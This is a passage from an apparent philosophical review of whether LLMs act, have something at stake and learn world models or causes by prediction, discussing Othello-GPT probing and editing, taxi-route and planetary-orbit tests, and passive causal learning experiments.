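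Goldstein and Levinstein test LLMs against two views of what beliefs and desires are. Interpretationists hold, roughly, that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best way to make sense of what it does. Representationalists identify beliefs and desires with internal representations that play the right parts in producing action. On both views, much depends on whether an LLM's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as the pursuit of goals. That explanation would be hard to apply to a chatbot that defended a policy and then attacked it just as fluently after a trivial change to the prompt's wording. Goldstein and Levinstein think that the behaviour of LLMs in games suggests real plans of action, but that the data is not decisive.

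Better evidence could resolve Goldstein and Levinstein's uncertainty. If LLMs turned out to pursue the same goals steadily across many situations, Goldstein and Levinstein would have a strong reason to credit them with desires, but Goddu and colleagues would still attribute those goals to the people who built the system. Goldstein and Levinstein also mention, without assessing it, the possibility that LLMs differ so much from familiar minds that there is no fact about how our existing concepts apply to them. People would then have to decide which concepts would be most useful, and that decision would settle part of the argument over the word "agent".

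### Whether tool-using systems act

Goddu and colleagues wrote that LLMs "do not really do anything at all" when most people knew LLMs as chatbots. Developers now also train them with reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a task, a program or a person scores the result, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Many of these systems can edit files, run programs and browse the web, choosing each step after seeing the result of the last. The evaluator METR rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then measures the length of task that such systems complete about half the time. In November 2026 it reported that this length was growing rapidly.

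Suppose such a system finds that a program crashes, deletes one line, and runs the program again to see whether the crash has gone. The system has done something in the ordinary sense of "do", and its test is also a causal intervention in Pearl's sense. The letter contrasts this kind of difference-making with guessing what comes next.

It is less clear that the system has action-outcome learning. Reinforcement resembles the way a rat learns to press a lever for food, but a rat can also press a lever out of habit. Psychologists such as Anthony Dickinson, whose work the letter cites, distinguish action-outcome learning from habit by making the food unpleasant after the rat has learned to press, for instance by pairing it with illness. They then return the rat to the lever without delivering food. A rat that connects pressing with that food presses less, while a rat acting from habit keeps pressing.

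One could test an LLM agent similarly by telling it, halfway through a job, that nobody wants the final report any more, and seeing whether it drops the steps that served only the report. A capable agent would probably pass. Paul's concession about action-outcome learning therefore seems easier to defend for a model trained only on text than for such an agent. But nobody has to tell the rat that the food has become unpleasant. The report loses its value for the user, and the agent adjusts because developers trained it to follow the user's wishes.

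In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) give a more exact enactivist account of what is missing. They judge both LLMs and the extensions that make them resemble agents by three conditions. An agent has to be an individual that its own activity produces and maintains, generate its own norms or goals, and be a lasting source of its interactions with its surroundings. They conclude that an LLM fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third.

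Long tasks matter most for the condition about interaction. A chatbot waits for each message, but an agent that works for hours after one instruction is the source of most of what it does in that time, though it didn't choose the task. Running for longer or using more tools doesn't make a system meet the other two conditions, which are maintaining itself and wanting things.

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, question whether agency should count as purely a property of an individual system. If they are right, "Does the LLM act?" may be a badly framed question, since a coding agent's work also depends on the user who asked for it and the company that trained the model. But a surgeon also depends on nurses and a hospital, and we still say that the surgeon acts.

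### Having something at stake

For an enactivist, the agent that fixes the program has nothing of its own at stake. If the repair fails, the user may lose money, but the agent is no worse off, whereas a bacterium that fails to find sugar dies. Reinforcement does change a network after a failure, but the network does not need high scores to continue existing the way an animal needs food.

A functionalist can reply that this makes life a requirement for knowledge by definition. Hussain and colleagues make a similar charge against people who define cognition as human. They call that view logically valid but "unproductively restrictive", and point out that researchers learned a great deal by applying concepts once reserved for humans to other animals. They also warn that rejecting LLM cognition on principle may have no testable consequences.

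Accusing someone of favouring living things goes further than accusing them of favouring humans, and enactivists have a better defence than the people Hussain and colleagues had in mind. Enactivists credit even bacteria with a little cognition, so they can hardly be guilty of favouring humans. They also give a reason for requiring life. An organism has to keep acting to stay alive, so some things are good or bad for it, and its responses can succeed or fail by a standard that nobody else has set. On their view, a system without needs has no standard of its own, so its answers are right or wrong only for us.

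The functionalist therefore must show that such a standard could come from somewhere else. Coelho Mollo and Millière attempt this by arguing that training gives internal states functions that they can perform well or badly. Enactivists may object that developers choose what training rewards, so the standard is still the developers'. But farmers chose which sheepdogs to breed, and it doesn't follow that a sheepdog's skill at judging where a sheep will run is the farmer's.

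Suppose a developer gave an LLM agent a bank account and let it run only for as long as it earned enough to pay for its own computing. The agent would have to keep acting to continue existing. If enactivists agreed that it had something at stake, they would be defining need by its role in a system, as functionalists do, and biology would no longer be essential. They could instead argue that the agent has nothing at stake because it only pays for its hardware, whereas a cell builds and repairs itself out of what it takes in. They would then need to explain why knowing where the sugar is should depend on building and repairing oneself in that way.

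## Experiments on what networks learn by prediction

Experiments can show whether a network trained only to predict develops a world model and whether it uses that model to predict, though they cannot settle whether knowledge requires a life. Paul doubted that LLMs have any world models. The question is hard to study in ordinary text because nobody can write down the complete state of the world that a newspaper describes. It is easier to study in a board game, where the complete state can be read from the board.

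### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player has to know the colours of discs all over the board to tell which moves are legal, and a disc can change colour many times in a game.

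The researchers trained a small GPT network, which they called Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. The lists gave the square where each disc landed, but not the colours or the flips. The network's vocabulary was 60 "words", one for each square that players can fill, and nothing in its design indicated that C4 is next to C5. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on four-fifths of a collection of about 140,000 championship games.

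On games it had not seen, the version trained on random games chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorising games can't explain the 0.01% rate, because it rose only to 0.02% when the researchers took one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

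They then used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the network. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a given fact from a network's internal activity. Here, each probe took the 512 numbers that made up one layer's activity after a given move and classified a particular square as empty, black or white. The best probes got 1.7% of squares wrong in the network trained on random games, 9.4% in the championship network and about 26% in an untrained network.

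The comparison with an untrained network matters because the list of moves determines the board. A powerful enough probe could compute the board from any trace of the moves, so it would do well on an untrained network too. These probes did not do well on it, so training must have made the board much easier to read from the network.

### Why the edits matter more than the probes

A probe could find information that has no effect on what a network does, just as a botanist can read past droughts from a tree's rings even though the tree makes no use of that record.

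To test whether Othello-GPT uses the board, Li and colleagues adjusted its internal activity in small steps until the probe's output for one disc changed colour, say from white to black on E6. They repeated this at each later layer, because those layers would otherwise have drawn on traces of the original board. Then they let the network finish its prediction. If it used the board, it should now have favoured the moves that were legal on the altered board.

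The network's predictions nearly always matched the legal moves on the edited board. The researchers counted an error for each legal move the network left out and each illegal move it included. Over 1,000 cases the average was 0.12 errors, against 2.68 if the edits had had no effect. In another 1,000 cases they used boards that no legal game could produce, and the average was 0.06, against 2.59. The network could not have memorized the right moves for those boards, because no game in its training data contained them.

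Researchers who edit a network's activations in this way show that the encoded board affects the network's predictions, but not that the network has any grasp of cause and effect, which is the subject of the letter's argument about prediction.

In the original paper, linear probes, which only multiply the network's internal numbers by fixed weights and add them up, got more than 20% of squares wrong even in the trained networks. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that Othello-GPT encodes squares as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. With that coding, the accuracy of a linear probe rose from about 75% to 99.6%. Converting "mine" to "black" requires combining it with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum cannot do. *Linear Latent World Models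 in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found that the "mine" and "yours" coding worked with linear probes, even in a network with a single layer.

Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc on the represented board by adding one vector to the network's activity at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors. The success of such a simple edit makes it less likely that the board was an artifact of a complicated probe. However, Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves and doesn't play for either side, so the word "mine" is the researchers' label.

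### A board made of many small rules

Finding the board inside the network does not show how the network computes it. A person would update a mental picture of the board after every move, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers, and Nanda and colleagues point out that a network of this type would need about 60 to apply a whole game's updates one after another. They also found that late in a game the network often computes the legal moves before its layers contain a fully correct board, perhaps because simpler rules are enough when few squares are empty. Editing the internal board still changed the network's late-game moves as predicted, so it seems to use both the board and simpler rules.

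In 2024, researchers who traced individual neurons concluded that Othello-GPT probably works out the state of the board using many independent rules of thumb. One neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It then pushes the network towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule doesn't carry over to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It is sometimes wrong, but later layers usually correct the error. The researchers could not rule out that the network had also learned a single compact method.

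This counts against a strong reading of the Othello results, on which the network learned the rule of the game as a person would state it. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the network has a world model, because the network still computes the state of the board, however clumsily, and the edits show that it uses the result. It also weakens Yildirim and Paul's suggestion that a network will recover a few governing variables because it has to compress its training data, since Othello-GPT apparently had enough capacity for many local rules.

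### Taxi routes and planetary orbits

Making legal moves may be too easy a test. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that ignored the board and picked columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

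They proposed two stricter tests. If two lists of moves lead to the same position, a network should allow the same continuations after both. If the lists lead to different positions, it should accept continuations that are legal in one and reject them in the other. They applied these tests to networks trained on turn-by-turn directions through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections, and to the two versions of Othello-GPT. The table gives scores out of 100.

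| Training data | Legal next step | Same position treated alike | Different positions told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| Taxi, random routes | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Othello, championship games | 95 | 0 | 27 |
| Othello, random games | 100 | 98 | 100 |

The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of journeys it had not seen, and a probe could usually read the taxi's current location from its activity. But when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. Replacing 10% of its turns reduced the share to 6%. The network trained on random routes still completed nearly every journey with 10% of its turns replaced. But even the map the researchers drew from this network's directions included impossible streets and flyovers that do not exist.

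The main Othello-GPT result holds up under the stricter tests only for the version trained on random games. Expert games and efficient driving routes rarely show what follows from an odd move, whereas random ones do so constantly. An enactivist might see this as some support for the idea that learning depends on trying things out, although the network learned only from records of such attempts.

The failures also depend on the network's design. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* found that the 2025 study's 48-layer networks did substantially better on the taxi test than shallower ones, while wider networks gained little. Researchers still use the test to compare training methods. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), for example, uses it for networks that learn to predict several steps ahead.

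Vafa and colleagues also tested full-size LLMs, using puzzles about who sits where in a row of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But it scored only 21 out of 100 on a test of whether it treated two sets of clues alike when they allowed the same arrangements, and the best of the eight LLMs scored 53. All eight are now old, so the gap between solving a puzzle and keeping track of it consistently matters more than the scores.

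A second study by some of the same researchers drew on the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would go, and Isaac Newton later explained their paths with a law of gravity that also applied to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further on examples of the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to *m₁m₂/r²*, the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the best-fitting formula was cos(cos(2.19*m₁*)), which doesn't include distance. The best-fitting formulas for other samples were different.

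A light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, but the force on it does, so part of the force law may have been hard to recover from positions. The comparison program that found Newton's law had access to the masses. Still, a formula containing cosines of cosines is hard to see as close to Newton's law.

The same study tested whether networks that had learned Othello would use the board position in a new task. The researchers gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained the networks on a few examples, and checked whether different lists of moves that led to the same board got the same label. A transformer, the type of network behind Othello-GPT, scored 0.70 after learning Othello and 0.71 without having learned it. When the researchers trained another network to report the board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. It had apparently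 kept as much of the board as its original task required. This fits Yildirim and Paul's expectation that training would favour only as much detail as common tasks justify.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) defends the more optimistic view. Seven language models, including three with about 7 billion parameters, were trained on Othello, and with enough random games all seven chose illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Yuan and Søgaard then rotated one model's internal activity to line it up with another's, without using any information about which positions corresponded. The similarity after alignment ranged from about 73% to 97%. They conclude that different designs converge on the same features of the board, and consider this stronger evidence than probes provide.

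The agreement between models is useful evidence that the original result was not a quirk of one network. But models can agree because they have learned the same shortcuts, and the comparison used versions trained on only 20,000 games. Those trained on random games still made illegal moves between about a quarter and two-fifths of the time, so any representation of the board they shared was not yet reliable. Models first trained on ordinary language tended to do slightly worse than those that were not, which gives little reason to think that language had taught them anything useful about boards.

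### Degrees of understanding

These results are hard to reduce to a yes or no answer about whether models understand. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) proposes three levels of understanding. The lowest is conceptual understanding, in which a network has an internal feature that connects the many ways a thing can appear. In state-of-the-world understanding, the network also links features to represent particular facts and keeps track of changes. Principled understanding requires a compact mechanism that unifies many facts, rather than a memorised list of them.

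Their main example of a concept comes from a full-size LLM, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers found a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and responded more strongly to that bridge than to others. When they fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". The feature clearly affects what the model writes, but this edit is less exact evidence of a world model than the Othello edits, because the Othello researchers could say beforehand which moves should become legal.

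Critics cite "grokking" as evidence for the principled level. A researcher discovered it after accidentally leaving a training run going. A network that seems only to have memorised its examples can suddenly start to get new cases right, usually while becoming simpler inside. This simplification is the compression that Yildirim and Paul hoped for. Grokking shows that prediction can lead to such compression, but not how often it does.

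On this scale, Othello-GPT seems to reach the middle level because it tracks a changing board, but its rules of thumb are a reason to doubt that it reaches the top level. The orbit network predicts well but shows no sign of having learned the underlying principle. Beckmann and Queloz expect such mixtures, because sophisticated and crude mechanisms can coexist in one model, and they recommend asking which mechanism handles a given task. They assume that understanding is a grasp of connections, and enactivists could reject that assumption while accepting all the findings.

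### Whether prediction can teach causes

Even a perfect model of the Othello board would not answer the letter's argument that prediction cannot produce the idea of making something happen. The traffic-light example illustrates this informally, and a small invented survey shows how serious the objection is.

Suppose that 50 people out of 100 drink coffee in the evening, and 40 of those 50 sleep badly. Of the 50 who don't drink it, 10 sleep badly. Coffee might ruin people's sleep, bad sleepers might drink more coffee because they are tired, or night shifts might lead to both. Each explanation can produce these figures, but they don't all imply the same result if everybody gave up coffee. If coffee is the cause, 20 people out of 100 would sleep badly. In the other two cases, 50 still would. In Pearl's notation, P(bad sleep | no coffee) is 0.2 whichever explanation is right, but P(bad sleep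 | do(no coffee)) is 0.2 in the first case and 0.5 in the others. A survey of a million people would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, accept that observations rarely determine causal structure, but argue that a passive learner can also learn from other people's interventions. Someone who writes online that they gave up coffee for a month and slept no better is reporting an intervention, and it is still an intervention when an LLM learns from the report. The web is full of such reports, from scientific papers to accounts of people fixing their software, and many include explanations.

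Lampinen and colleagues tested what a passive learner can do with records of an expert's actions. In each round, five variables, A to E, influenced one another in a new pattern. The expert, a program, set each variable in turn to see what changed, then used the results to make one variable as large as possible. During training, the learner never acted and only learned to predict the expert's next action. The researchers also made sure that D did not influence E, even indirectly, in any training example.

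The learner then acted for itself in systems where D strongly influenced E. It ran the experiments, found the new connection, and used it to increase E, scoring close to the best possible result. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched rules based on correlations. In a version with ten variables, it also learned to experiment only on the five that a cue marked as relevant, including in combinations it had never seen. Follow-up tests confirmed that it had to intervene on the new system rather than just observe it.

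The researchers also tested Chinchilla, an LLM with 70 billion parameters that had learned only by predicting text. It had to change objects described in words to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. Given four worked examples in the prompt that covered two of the three properties, Chinchilla could discover that the third mattered, but only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had selected the examples for how well they worked.

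Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that their systems were small and contained no loops, and that few experiments were possible. They expect learners that act during training to do better in general, and they set out only to show what passive learning makes possible. A language model with no means of acting can propose an experiment but can't use the result unless somebody supplies it.

The letter's claim that no amount of prediction could support the idea of "making" or "doing" is therefore too broad if it covers predicting other people's experiments. It is much easier to defend if it covers only sequences like the lights on the wall, but LLMs don't learn from sequences like that. Goddu and colleagues could reply that the learner copied a strategy for finding causes without grasping what a cause is. They would then need to explain what such a grasp adds, since the strategy worked on causal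 connections the learner had never encountered. They could not easily say that the learner's success depends on watching living agents pursue their goals, because the expert it imitated was a computer program.

### Whose knowledge the board is

Goddu and colleagues do not discuss Othello-GPT, but their view that knowledge belongs to a tool's makers and users implies a response to the experiment. The Othello-GPT researchers already knew the rules of the game. They calculated the correct boards and used them to train the probe. Without that work, they would have seen the network's activity only as a list of numbers. On this view, the network is like a thermometer that people use the probe to read.

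That is a fair description of the probe, but it fits the edits less well. Othello-GPT's choice of moves depends on the encoded board whether or not anyone is reading it, so in one sense the information is there for the network as well as for the researchers. But a thermostat's reading is there for the thermostat in the same sense, and Paul excludes thermostats. A functionalist will look at how much more a network can do with its information, which the taxi and orbit tests help to measure. An enactivist will object that an illegal move does no harm to Othello-GPT. Even if a better network could handle every detour in Manhattan and recover Newton's law from the planets' orbits, the enactivist would still say that only the people using it had learned anything.
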